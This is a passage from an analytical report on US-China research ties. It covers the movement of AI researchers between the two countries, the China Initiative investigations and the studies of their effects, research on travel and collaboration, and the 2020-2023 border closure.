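| Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for each American-educated researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The rise in the share working in China is too large to be chance. The 2022 study covered only 867 authors of 186 papers, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. People who write a paper together often work in the same country, so those 867 authors might count as little more than 186 independent observations. Even then, chance would usually move a share of 27% by no more than about six percentage points, but the share rose by 14. A separate count by The Economist, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*,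 also found a rise. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

The fall from 46 to 30 is much weaker evidence. About 400 people in the 2022 sample worked in the United States. Even if all of them had been Chinese, a ratio of 46 to one would mean the sample contained fewer than nine American-educated researchers in China. Two or three more could have produced most of the change. Some of the researchers counted as American may be Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned home.

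By either ratio, people move overwhelmingly in one direction. Over the past two years, China has created a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Yet the Carnegie figures imply that only a few percent of AI researchers working in China earned their first degree abroad.

This imbalance affects what each side can know about the other. An American laboratory usually has several people who grew up in China and can explain how a Chinese university works or what a ministry's announcement probably means. Chinese laboratories employ people who studied in the West and came back, but almost nobody who grew up there. The United States may well have gained more understanding of the other side from these exchanges than China has, provided its officials ask the researchers what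 they know. Americans who fear that China is learning more are thinking of know-how.

The share of Chinese-educated people among AI researchers in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. It rose even though more Chinese graduates stayed at home, because China produced so many more of the researchers. Chinese researchers who go abroad have become a smaller share of their generation, but their number has grown. Those who had studied in China and worked abroad made up about 20% of the 2022 sample and 18% of the 2025 sample, and the conference more than doubled in size between the two.

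### Why careers lag behind policy

When AI researchers choose a graduate school, they are often also choosing the country where they will spend their career. In the 2022 data, 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90% of those who went to graduate school in China stayed in China, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024).

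IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that the effects of recent visa limits and cuts to research funding may not show up in the data yet. A Chinese student who started a doctorate in California in 2019 might have finished in 2024, joined an American company and published at NeurIPS in 2025. That student appears in the Carnegie data as a Chinese researcher in the United States, regardless of US policy in 2025. The absence of a student who failed to get a visa in 2025 will not show in American conference papers until about 2030.

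*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had chosen to work at American institutions before relations got worse. All had taken their first degrees in China and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 were elsewhere. Suspicion had driven out few of them, but some of those who left were influential, such as Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI.

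A loss of trust would appear last among people who have already settled, because leaving means giving up a job and often a home. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that the United States has lost some of its ability to attract new arrivals, which fits the rise in the share of Chinese graduates who stay in China. Ma and Yang give two likely reasons for that rise: China's AI industry offers more jobs, and American visa rules, tighter since 2020, keep some graduates out. According to InfoCom, Ma also says Chinese pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. The Carnegie data can't separate these causes. If better jobs explain most of the change, a more welcoming visa policy would bring back fewer students than its supporters hope.

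The lag also means that a drop in joint papers would be a late sign of weakening ties. Two scientists who shared an office in 2012 can write together for decades without meeting again. Li Yaqi, who studies American and Chinese AI policy at a research school in Singapore, says in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that the movement of people "kept each side legible to the other". If fewer young researchers move, the number of joint papers could hold steady for years while the number of people who can interpret the other country shrinks.

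### Joint papers as evidence of trust

Coauthors have usually trusted each other with unpublished ideas and their reputations. As in the contact experiments, trust in one person does not necessarily extend to the rest of that person's country, let alone its government.

Many joint papers are written by people who already knew each other. MERICS found that most of the European-Chinese papers involved no formal partnership between institutions, and that they often grew out of long-standing ties between individual scientists. Many of the researchers with European addresses were probably Chinese citizens studying or doing research in Europe. A paper by a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Manchester and her former classmates in Nanjing counts as British-Chinese collaboration, but it may not have taught anyone born in Britain anything about China.

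Such papers still help build trust, because the people who write them know both countries. But the benefit depends on a small group who are more likely than their colleagues to face suspicion from both governments, through American investigations or Chinese exit rules.

A change in the number of joint papers can also have little to do with trust. Scientists may stop working with a colleague they trust because they fear losing a grant, or start working with someone they hardly know because that person's government is paying. A fall in collaboration after a new rule shows that the rule had an effect, but it does not show that researchers trust each other less.

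None of these studies measured what researchers believed about the other country, so they can't show whether working together corrected any misperceptions. A better test would measure researchers' beliefs before and after their first joint project, and compare them with the beliefs of researchers whose planned projects fell through for unrelated reasons, such as a lost grant.

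## What happened when the United States investigated scientists' ties to China

In 2018, the US government abruptly began investigating scientists' ties to China on a large scale. Joint research between the two countries changes for many reasons at once, so a fall in joint papers is hard to trace to any one policy. To isolate the effect of the investigations, economists have compared the scientists most exposed to them with similar scientists who were less exposed.

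### The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. Its stated purpose was to stop Chinese economic espionage, including at universities. According to a Department of Justice fact sheet (2020), about 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had started its own inquiries that August. Its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about foreign money and influence that scientists had not disclosed. The NIH could suspend a scientist's grants, and some universities dismissed the scientists involved. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions in the cases known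 by July 2021, about 90% of which involved China.

According to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, the Justice Department never published an official count of China Initiative cases or defined what made a case part of the programme. The department's web page listed 71 prosecutions in June 2021. About two dozen academic scientists eventually faced charges. Few of the cases included a charge of economic espionage (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, *Scientific Isolation?*, 2025). Many concerned scientists who had applied for federal grants without mentioning a post or income in China.

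Only some of these charges held up in court. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme and of tax offences. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after his first trial ended in a hung jury. By 2024, judges had overturned all four convictions of Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer in Kansas. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest, admitting that they could no longer meet their burden of proof (Dechert, *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*). The few convictions of professors of Chinese descent were for false statements or similar offences, and none was for espionage or theft.

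Matthew Olsen, the new head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022 after a months-long review. Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022) quotes his conclusion that it was "not the right approach". In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), Olsen argued that grouping cases by country had made people think the department held those with Chinese ties to a different standard. He also defended the department's motives. The department continued to prosecute Chinese espionage under a broader strategy that covered other hostile states.

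The NIH inquiries outlasted the China Initiative. In 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

### How the comparison works

Jia and colleagues studied American life scientists who led research teams. The affected group had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group had published with scientists in other foreign countries, but not with anyone in China up to 2018. Because the researchers grouped people by their publications from years earlier, nobody could switch groups in response to the investigations.

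On average, the papers an affected scientist published in a year had 384 citations in total for 2015–2018 and 147 for 2019–2021, a fall of 62%. Some fall was inevitable, because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. The comparison group's average fell by 58%, from 114 to 48. If the affected group's average had fallen at the same rate, it would have been 161. The actual figure was about 9% lower, and this difference is the estimated effect of the investigations.

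This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the investigations the two groups would have followed parallel paths. They did so before 2019, which makes the assumption more believable. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier output, Jia and colleagues estimate a loss of about 10% in citations but only 2% in papers.

The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. China's pandemic border closure might have harmed the same scientists, but it would not explain the timing or the difference between fields.

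Three other teams used similar comparisons. Aghion and colleagues studied researchers in China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared scientists in the United States whose names suggested Chinese ethnicity with those whose names did not. It dated the change from 2016, when anti-Chinese rhetoric rose during Trump's first presidential campaign. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed the research grants and topics of American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues.

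| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with earlier Chinese co-authors | 78,086 with other foreign co-authors | Papers down 2%, citations down 10% |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | Papers down 1%, citations down 6%, papers in top journals down 9% |
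| Flynn and colleagues | 45,177 US-based scientists with Chinese names | 228,139 similar scientists with other names | Papers down 8%, rate of stopping publication up 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three earlier papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | Federal funding down 17.5% |

### What each side lost

The Chinese researchers who had relied on American co-authors kept publishing at almost the same rate, but in less prestigious journals. They found new co-authors as easily as the comparison group did, but these had weaker publication records than the Americans they replaced.

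Chinese researchers' losses depended on what their American co-authors had contributed. In most laboratory sciences, the last author listed on a paper is the senior scientist who guided the project and provided the resources. Chinese researchers who had depended on American last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals. Those whose American co-authors had mostly been middle authors, who usually play a supporting role, had no clear loss. American partners seem to have mattered most for their direction and resources, which are harder to replace than supporting work.

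How many papers China as a whole lost as a result is very uncertain. Aghion and colleagues directly measured a loss of 355 papers a year in top journals, about 1% of what China published in them in 2017, but only among the researchers in their sample. They estimate a total loss of about 12,000 papers in 2021 by assuming that other researchers in China lost as much from each missing American co-author. That is probably too high, because they had chosen the researchers who relied on Americans most. Even if the loss was that large, China's output in top journals kept growing.

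Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss of output among researchers in China who had relied on American science. This is less contradictory than it seems, because they defined reliance by whose papers a researcher cited, and someone who loses an American co-author can still read American papers. Their data also end in 2019, before some of the projects that the investigations interrupted would have produced papers.

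American scientists did not make up for lost Chinese partners by working more with scientists from other countries. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom had used laboratories or equipment in China or recruited students through their colleagues there. Two had lost NIH funding for several years. Others could legally have continued their joint projects but feared making a mistake on a disclosure form.

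### Fear among people nobody had accused

Most of the damage in the United States must have been to the work of scientists whom the NIH never investigated. The 214 known cases are equal in number to only 0.6% of the affected group in Jia and colleagues' study. Even if all 214 scientists belonged to that group, had ten times the average number of citations and then stopped publishing, the group's citations would have fallen by about 6%. The effect was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than at others.

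Flynn and colleagues found that output fell just as much among ethnically Chinese scientists who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses. It also fell among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America. The decline began in 2016, so the investigations cannot have caused all of it.

The same study examined 129,223 CVs of doctoral students from around the world. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students were 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, relative to the average rate of enrolment there. They became more likely to study in other English-speaking countries, but no more likely to study in China. The study also used application records from two American universities. Applications from Chinese citizens fell by about a third, relative to those from other applicants, at the university in a Republican-leaning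 state, but did not fall in this way at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Two universities are a small sample, but visa refusals can't explain a difference in who applied.

Some of the effect that Jia and colleagues attribute to the investigations may have come from a more general hostility towards China. But their comparison group included Asian scientists without Chinese co-authors. If hostility harmed those scientists too, the comparison understates the total damage.

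*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which became a journal article in 2023, provides the best-known evidence on how scientists felt. It reports a survey that 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities answered between December 2021 and March 2022.

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65% were worried about collaborating with China.
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States.
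- 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

These figures probably exaggerate the fear. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and frightened scientists were more likely to answer. A separate 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities, which Flynn and colleagues cite, did have a comparison group. It found that 51% of Chinese scientists had considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists.

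Scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants were afraid of the US government rather than of their Chinese colleagues. Among them, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% thought that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion.

Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States to China. By 2018, the yearly number of early-career scientists returning was four to five times the 2005–2010 level, and the number of experienced scientists was three to four times that level. The rise then accelerated, and by 2021 both numbers were five to six times the 2005–2010 level outside the life sciences. In the life sciences, returns slowed among early-career scientists but increased among experienced ones. The total number who left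 was still very small compared with the number who stayed.

One of the people who left was Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article thanking Trump for sending him home circulated widely on Chinese social media. China was also offering returning scientists money and prestige, so his departure doesn't show how much the investigations mattered.

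### Changing the subject

Scientists who stayed could also protect themselves by changing their research topic. Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics after his case collapsed. Li and colleagues measured how common such changes were by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those the scientist had cited before. Scores ranged from 0 for an identical mix of journals to 1 for no overlap.

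From 2019, scientists with earlier Chinese co-authors changed research topics more than similar scientists without Chinese co-authors, often before winning any new grant. Among the scientists with Chinese co-authors, those who kept to their old topics lost the most funding, while those who changed topics the most received about as much federal money as the comparison group.

This doesn't prove that changing topics saved anyone's funding, because scientists chose whether to change, and those who were good at winning grants may have found it easier to start again. Early-career scientists and scientists of Asian descent got no clear protection from changing topics. In fields such as nanotechnology, electronics and digital hardware, people who changed topics lost more funding than those who didn't. Scientists who move to a new field also give up years of expertise, and their papers in that field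 tend to attract fewer citations.

By the end of 2021, 92% of the affected group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group. Asian scientists made up 56% of the affected group but 64% of those who stopped.

### The case for the investigations

Defenders of the investigations can point out that many of the undisclosed ties were real. If a funder doesn't know that a scientist has a second laboratory in China, it can't tell whether it is paying for the same work twice or whether a contract promises the results to someone else. There was also espionage. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal trade secrets from American aviation companies. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute's page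 on the China Initiative.

But Xu's targets were companies, and the evidence against universities was much weaker. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing to China. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, whose readers include many of the researchers under suspicion.

Someone who wants to slow China's progress may also see a decline in joint research as a success. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, notes that joint work in critical technologies peaked in 2019 and concludes that the new policies are having an effect. CSIS accepts that limiting Chinese access to research may be worth some harm to American science, but wants policymakers to know how much harm it does.

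None of the four studies can separate the theft that investigations prevented from the legitimate research they discouraged. The studies count papers, citations and grants, but someone who gives up stealing technology may publish as much as before. A fall in joint papers also doesn't show whether the lost projects would have leaked something valuable or were harmless, such as tests of a new asthma treatment. The theft of one important military technology could do more harm than the loss of thousands of papers.

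Some evidence still bears on how well the deterrence was targeted. Scientists with no ties to China became less productive, although they had no undisclosed Chinese posts to give up. Life scientists across most institutions lost citations, though much of their work had little to do with national security. Li and colleagues found larger funding losses in what they call high-risk fields, several of which governments regard as sensitive. This is weak evidence that the pressure was greatest where the danger was greatest, because they defined high risk by how many scientists in a field had stopped publishing.

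A better test would compare changes in joint work with China's military universities and with its ordinary hospitals. If the investigations deterred mainly dangerous collaboration, work with the military universities should have fallen much more than work with the hospitals. Even this test would require an independent measure of theft, because the number of prosecutions depends on how hard prosecutors look.

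### What may carry over to AI

Jia and colleagues studied only the life sciences. The other three teams included computing but did not estimate separate effects for AI. Conclusions about AI researchers are therefore extrapolations, and some are more reliable than others.

The fear probably extends to AI researchers. In Xie and colleagues' survey, engineers and computer scientists were much more likely than other respondents to consider avoiding federal grants, mainly because they were more afraid of doing research. Li and colleagues found that scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

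The loss of funding is less likely to carry over to AI, because companies do much of the most advanced research without federal grants. A lost partner may also be easier to replace, since AI researchers can often download a Chinese team's model and code, while a biologist may need patients or equipment that only a Chinese hospital has. But AI researchers may still need a willing colleague to tell them about an unpublished training method or warn them of a dangerous flaw.

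The loss of students could matter more in AI than in medicine because so many AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Any loss will take several years to appear in career data, and the United States has meanwhile added visa restrictions.

The investigations also fell hardest on the people best able to explain each country to the other. An American university planning a workshop with Chinese AI safety researchers would probably ask for help from a professor who speaks Chinese and has former classmates in Beijing. That professor would have to decide whether the workshop was worth the risk of being investigated.

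## What travel studies and the pandemic closure show

The investigations made many American scientists wary of colleagues in China, but they could still visit them until March 2020, when China closed its border to nearly all foreigners for almost three years. How much harm the closure did depends partly on what people gain by meeting in person, which economists had already measured in settings unrelated to China.

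### Whether meeting in person matters

In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. Nearly 3,000 papers were on the programme. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin used the programme to work out who would have met, then compared later joint work among these people with joint work among participants in the three previous meetings. They accounted for general trends by using a similar conference in the Midwest that went ahead every year. Their data cover 17,467 academics.

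The cancellation made people 16% less likely to write a paper with someone else on the programme. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, they were expected to produce 624 joint papers but produced 548. Collaboration between institutions fell, while collaboration within the same university did not clearly change.

The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published in total. They may have found other partners, though the evidence for that is weak. If scientists do replace partners this way, a closed border could leave both countries' research output almost intact but reduce the number of researchers who know each other across it, because the replacement for a colleague in Beijing is often someone closer to home.

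Cheaper travel, unlike a cancelled conference, increases collaboration. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, studied what happened when Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, began flying between US cities with universities. Fares on the new routes fell by 17–19%. Among 758 pairs of chemists at opposite ends of these routes, the number of joint papers rose by about 66% (plausible range 30% to 110%), from a low base of one paper per pair every nine years on average. Joint work had not been rising before the flights began, and it did not rise on routes that Southwest abandoned within two years.

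Mathematicians, who don't need each other's laboratories, increased their joint work by about 28%. AI researchers are probably more like mathematicians than chemists in this respect, because they can use a distant computer without travelling to it.

In both studies, people chose whom to talk to. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues partly randomized this in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Applicants for Harvard Medical School grants in medical imaging had to attend an evening event. The experimenters randomly assigned about 400 researchers to 12 rooms to discuss each other's ideas for 90 minutes. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the ideas and contact details of participants from all the rooms.

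Two people who had shared a room were still 75% more likely to apply for a grant together (0.28% of pairs, compared with 0.16%). Only about 6,500 pairs shared a room, so the effect amounts to roughly eight extra pairs applying and is barely distinguishable from chance.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied a longer meeting, the Gordon Research Conference, where 80 to 150 scientists spend a week together at a remote site. They compared 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in the 1990s with similar scientists who had not. Collaboration with other attendees rose by 9.4% among people who had never written with anyone there, and by 19.5% among those who had. Some people go to a conference to see a co-author, so the second figure may include projects they had already planned. Junior scientists benefited more than senior ones.

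All four studies measure collaboration, and none includes data on whether people trust each other. A cheaper plane ticket can make a joint project worthwhile for two chemists even if they trust each other no more than before. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* offers slightly more direct evidence about trust. It found that scientists who had served together on American grant panels cited each other more for up to ten years, and that the effect grew with the number of times they met. One meeting is enough to learn that someone exists, so the increase with further meetings suggests that getting to know the person matters too.

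The scientists in these studies also worked mostly in one country. They needed no visas to meet, and nobody was likely to investigate them for doing so. A meeting between an American and a Chinese researcher might matter more, because they have fewer other ways to get to know each other. It might also matter less, because their governments may prevent them from working together afterwards.

### China's closed border, 2020 to 2023

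On 28 March 2020 China suspended nearly all existing visas and residence permits. Diplomats could still enter, and other foreigners could apply for a new visa for urgent humanitarian reasons or essential business in trade, science or technology. Many foreigners with jobs or families in China could return from September 2020, but most foreign students had to wait until August 2022.

People allowed to enter China might still be unable to get a flight. From late March 2020, China limited each airline to one flight a week on one route per country, and it later suspended routes on which several passengers had tested positive. Arrivals usually spent at least two weeks in quarantine, often in a hotel chosen by the authorities. China shortened the quarantine in 2022 and ended it on 8 January 2023.

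From February 2020 to November 2021, the United States had its own ban on entry for most foreigners who had been in China during the previous two weeks, though it later made exceptions for students.

AI researchers lost their main meeting places as well. NeurIPS took place online in 2020 and 2021. When it met in New Orleans in late 2022, attendees from Beijing still had to quarantine when they returned.

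The table shows how far travel fell and how much of it returned. The first and last flight figures come from CFR, and the middle one is the number the two governments allowed in August 2020. The student figures come from Open Doors, an annual survey by the Institute of International Education.

| | Before the closure | During the closure | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly nonstop flights between the two countries | 340 | 16 | 89 |
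| American students in China | 11,639 (2018–19) | 211 (2021–22) | Fewer than 2,000 (2023–24) |
| Chinese students in the United States | 372,532 (2019–20) | 290,086 (2021–22) | 265,919 (2024–25) |

The two student counts aren't quite comparable. Most of the Chinese students were taking whole degrees, while the Americans were earning credit towards a degree at home and often stayed for a term or less. The imbalance in time spent abroad is therefore larger than the imbalance in student numbers.

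No comparable series exists for visits by scholars. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, guessed in CSIS's *A Beijinger in Washington* that Americans and Chinese had made 2.5 to 3 million trips between the two countries in 2019. He thought that travel had since fallen by at least 95%, possibly 99.9%.

### Separating the pandemic from the quarrel

No study appears to isolate what the closure did to joint research between China and either the United States or Europe. Its effect is hard to separate because relations were getting worse in the same months. In March 2020 China expelled reporters from three American newspapers. In May Trump barred graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. In July he ended the Fulbright exchange programme with China, and each government closed one of the other's consulates. An American who gave up a project in Wuhan that summer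 could have done so because of the virus, the closed border, the China Initiative or a lost grant.

The pandemic also disrupted research in ways unrelated to travel. Laboratories closed, many parents had less time to work, and scientists around the world turned to studying the virus. Papers appear months or years after the work begins, so these effects are spread over several years of data.

Europe offers a rough comparison because Europeans faced the same Chinese border. In the publication counts described earlier, joint papers with China doubled as a share of Europe's AI research between 2017 and 2021, while the number of joint US-China AI papers grew by only 2.1% in 2021. If the border had been the main cause of the American slowdown, European work would probably have suffered too. But the European figure covers five years and could hide a slowdown at the end. Europe also had its own dispute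 with China, which in March 2021 sanctioned several European politicians and scholars, as well as MERICS, the think tank that counted those papers.

Japan would make a better comparison because it kept out most foreign visitors until October 2022 but stayed on good terms with the United States. If American collaboration with Japan fell almost as far below its earlier growth trend as collaboration with China did, the lack of travel would be the more likely explanation, but if it hardly fell below that trend, politics would be more likely.

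The travel studies suggest that such a test should focus on new partnerships. In the hurricane study, collaboration fell more clearly among people who had never written together than among established co-authors. Total counts of joint papers could hide such a fall because they include established co-authors working by email.

### Two scholars who travelled anyway

In 2022 Kennedy and Wang Jisi, a Peking University professor and one of China's best-known experts on the United States, each spent more than a month in the other's country. They had first met in 1994. The Henry Luce Foundation, a private American foundation, paid for the project, whose declared purpose was to show the value of meeting in person. Both men therefore had a reason to report that their trips had been worthwhile.

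Wang went first, in February and March. He had held more than 40 discussions in Washington and elsewhere by the time he spoke at CSIS, and nobody had told him they were optimistic about relations. He heard more pessimism than on his visits before 2019. He found that Americans who agreed that China was a problem disagreed about whether Taiwan, trade, technology or human rights mattered most, and about how tough to be. He thought the Biden administration's greater expertise on China made its pressure more systematic and therefore harder to deal with.

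The trip did not make Wang more hopeful about trust. In 2012 he and the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal had written about strategic distrust, the belief that the other state, whatever it says, aims in the long term to harm or contain one's own. They had hoped that governments could reduce it. Ten years later Wang expected the distrust to last a long time, and he wanted the two countries to stabilise relations and cooperate anyway.

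Kennedy was in mainland China from 7 September to 17 October, and he spent 13 days in quarantine in Taiwan and Beijing. In CSIS's *A Washingtonian in Beijing*, he said he had needed a Chinese phone number, a WeChat account, money in China and a team of helpers, and that a visitor who didn't speak fluent Chinese could hardly have managed.

He came home with several observations about the people he had met:

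- Acquaintances had warned him that nobody would want to be seen with an American, but few people refused to meet him.
- In private, Chinese experts disagreed about their government's support for Russia and about whether China could overcome American technology controls.
- Private talk was not always friendlier than official talk. Some people blamed the United States entirely for the decline in relations, even when they were alone with him.
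- People who once had good information about politics at the top were now guessing. They had no idea whom the coming Party congress would promote.

He also noticed things he would not have thought to ask about on a call, such as how much cleaner Beijing's air and rivers had become and how many companies were selling electric cars.

These discoveries gave Kennedy a better picture of Chinese opinion than of what Chinese leaders would do. In November 2022 he predicted that China would relax its zero-Covid policy step by step and never announce its end, but the government dropped most of the controls within a month. By his own account, his contacts in Beijing knew very little about top leaders' decisions, so they could not have warned him.

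Wang seems to have learned less from his visit that he couldn't have read at home. When Kennedy asked what had surprised him most, he said that nothing really had, though he mentioned small changes such as locked shelves in a pharmacy. Americans argue about China in newspapers, congressional hearings and podcasts that a scholar in Beijing can follow, while much of the Chinese debate takes place in private. If other visitors had similar experiences, closed borders harm Westerners' knowledge of China more than Chinese experts' knowledge of the United States.

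In their April 2023 report, *Breaking the Ice*, Kennedy and Wang acknowledge that relations had begun to deteriorate before the two societies lost physical contact. They argue that the loss of contact made relations worse by creating echo chambers. At the launch, Kennedy described echo chambers in Beijing and Washington that fed a vicious cycle, China Daily reported. Kennedy and Wang consider renewed contact necessary but not sufficient for stable relations.

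This is plausible, but two trips cannot prove it. Testing it would require knowing whether officials in each capital became more mistaken about the other after 2020, and nobody seems to have measured that. After Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, Kennedy himself said that each side questioned the other's basic motives and would not believe its promises, and he wondered whether more communication would just reinforce these views.

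### Online meetings as a substitute

A Chinese friend of several decades told Kennedy that he no longer needed to visit Washington. Everything was online, he said, and if he went to the State Department, officials would only read him their talking points.

He had a point, because much of what AI researchers exchange is already on the internet, including papers, code and downloadable models. There is also good evidence that electronic contact helps people work together. Catalini and colleagues cite a study which found that joining Bitnet, a forerunner of today's internet, made universities about 40% more likely to collaborate. The contact experiments described earlier found larger effects online than face to face, though their participants were mostly strangers with few secrets to protect.

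Online meetings also include people who cannot easily travel. A doctoral student with no travel budget can attend a seminar in another country, and a scientist who needs official permission to go abroad may be able to join a call without it.

The time difference is a greater burden for Americans than for Europeans. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a meeting at nine in the morning in Washington starts at nine or ten at night in Beijing. California is another three hours behind. Berlin is only six or seven hours behind Beijing, so the two cities share a few working hours.

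Surveillance is harder to work around. The China Project's *Censorship fears and vampire hours* (2020) describes a sociology student who had returned to Beijing and was taking her American classes on Zoom. When the professor played a song banned in mainland China, the student wondered whether her neighbours would report her.

Such fears had some basis. In June 2020 Zoom closed the accounts of activists outside mainland China who had held online meetings to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The company admitted that the Chinese government had asked it to act. Zoom later adopted a policy to protect academic meetings, but *The ‘Zoomification’ of Academia* (2021), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, points out that the policy does not apply when Zoom sees a legal or regulatory risk to itself.

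Kennedy found that people in China were often nervous about speaking online because anyone might be watching. They were also careful at first meetings and in groups where they didn't know everyone. At one such gathering, a participant began about ten sentences in a row with "Xi Jinping says". Kennedy thought it helped most that he was meeting some people for the tenth or twentieth time. Video calls can continue such relationships, but they offer little chance for private conversations, like those on the way to dinner, in which someone may admit to disagreeing with the official line.

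On a recorded call, a Chinese scientist's praise for safety cooperation is cheap talk, and so are an American official's approved notes.

How well online meetings work therefore depends on their purpose. Two co-authors who already know each other can probably finish a paper using only calls. A first conversation about whether a government means what it says about dangerous AI needs more privacy than a call can offer.

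Presidents are a partial exception, since their video calls are as official as their meetings. Wang thought Biden and Xi's meeting in Bali was more constructive than their five earlier online conversations. But the American midterm elections and the Chinese Communist Party congress had just ended, and both leaders may have been readier to compromise in any format.

### What came back after 2023

Senior scholars were among the first to travel again. A follow-up project by CSIS and Peking University held conferences in Beijing in July 2023 and in Washington that October. CSIS (2024) lists Sheehan among the American participants. Wang Jisi visited the United States in October 2025 (Hu, 2025) and again the following spring (Zhao, 2026), for about two weeks each time.

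The wider recovery was slow. Neysun Mahboubi, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, returned to China in June 2023 and wrote that scholarly exchange was "just a pale shadow of its former self" (The China Project's *An American legal scholar returns to China*). He found that Americans worried about cost and safety, and that Chinese colleagues had similar worries about visiting the United States. After quarantine ended, Scott Rozelle, a Stanford economist who joined the 2023 conferences, still counted 15 obstacles to research in China, such as closed archives and databases, and ten in the United States, such as refused visas for science students. According to Stanford FSI's *Scott Rozelle Joins Track Two Diplomacy Efforts on Scholarly Exchange*, exchange continued at a much lower level than five to ten years before.

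Younger people have been slower to go back. A contributor to CFR offered five young scholars and scientists places in a delegation to a health forum run by a US-China academic venture. Two never replied and the other three declined. The hosts were paying, so the cost of travel can't have been the reason, though five people are too few to generalize from.

When CFR counted flights, there were still only about a quarter as many as before. The pandemic is only part of the explanation here too. Russia closed its airspace to American airlines after invading Ukraine in 2022, while Chinese airlines can still take the shorter route across Siberia. American airlines therefore had little interest in adding flights, and they lobbied Washington to limit how many their Chinese competitors could add.

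The number of Chinese students in the United States kept falling after China reopened, so the closure can't be the only cause of the decline either. More than a quarter of a million were still enrolled in 2024–25. American AI laboratories will continue to recruit people who grew up in China, though perhaps fewer than they would like.

The supply of Westerners who have lived in China is in much worse shape. If 11,600 Americans a year had kept studying there, about 35,000 would have done so in the three academic years from 2020 to 2023, but just over 1,000 did. This gap overstates the effect of the closure alone, because the number had already fallen from a peak of nearly 15,000 in 2011–12. Most of the missing students would have stayed briefly and then worked on something else. But if even one in a hundred would have become a China specialist, the United States lost more than 300 specialists.

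Chinese officials also complained about the shortage. In May 2022, according to China Daily, Qin Gang, then China's ambassador in Washington, said that some American experts on China spoke no Chinese and relied on second-hand information. He did not mention that his government had by then kept out nearly all American students for two years.

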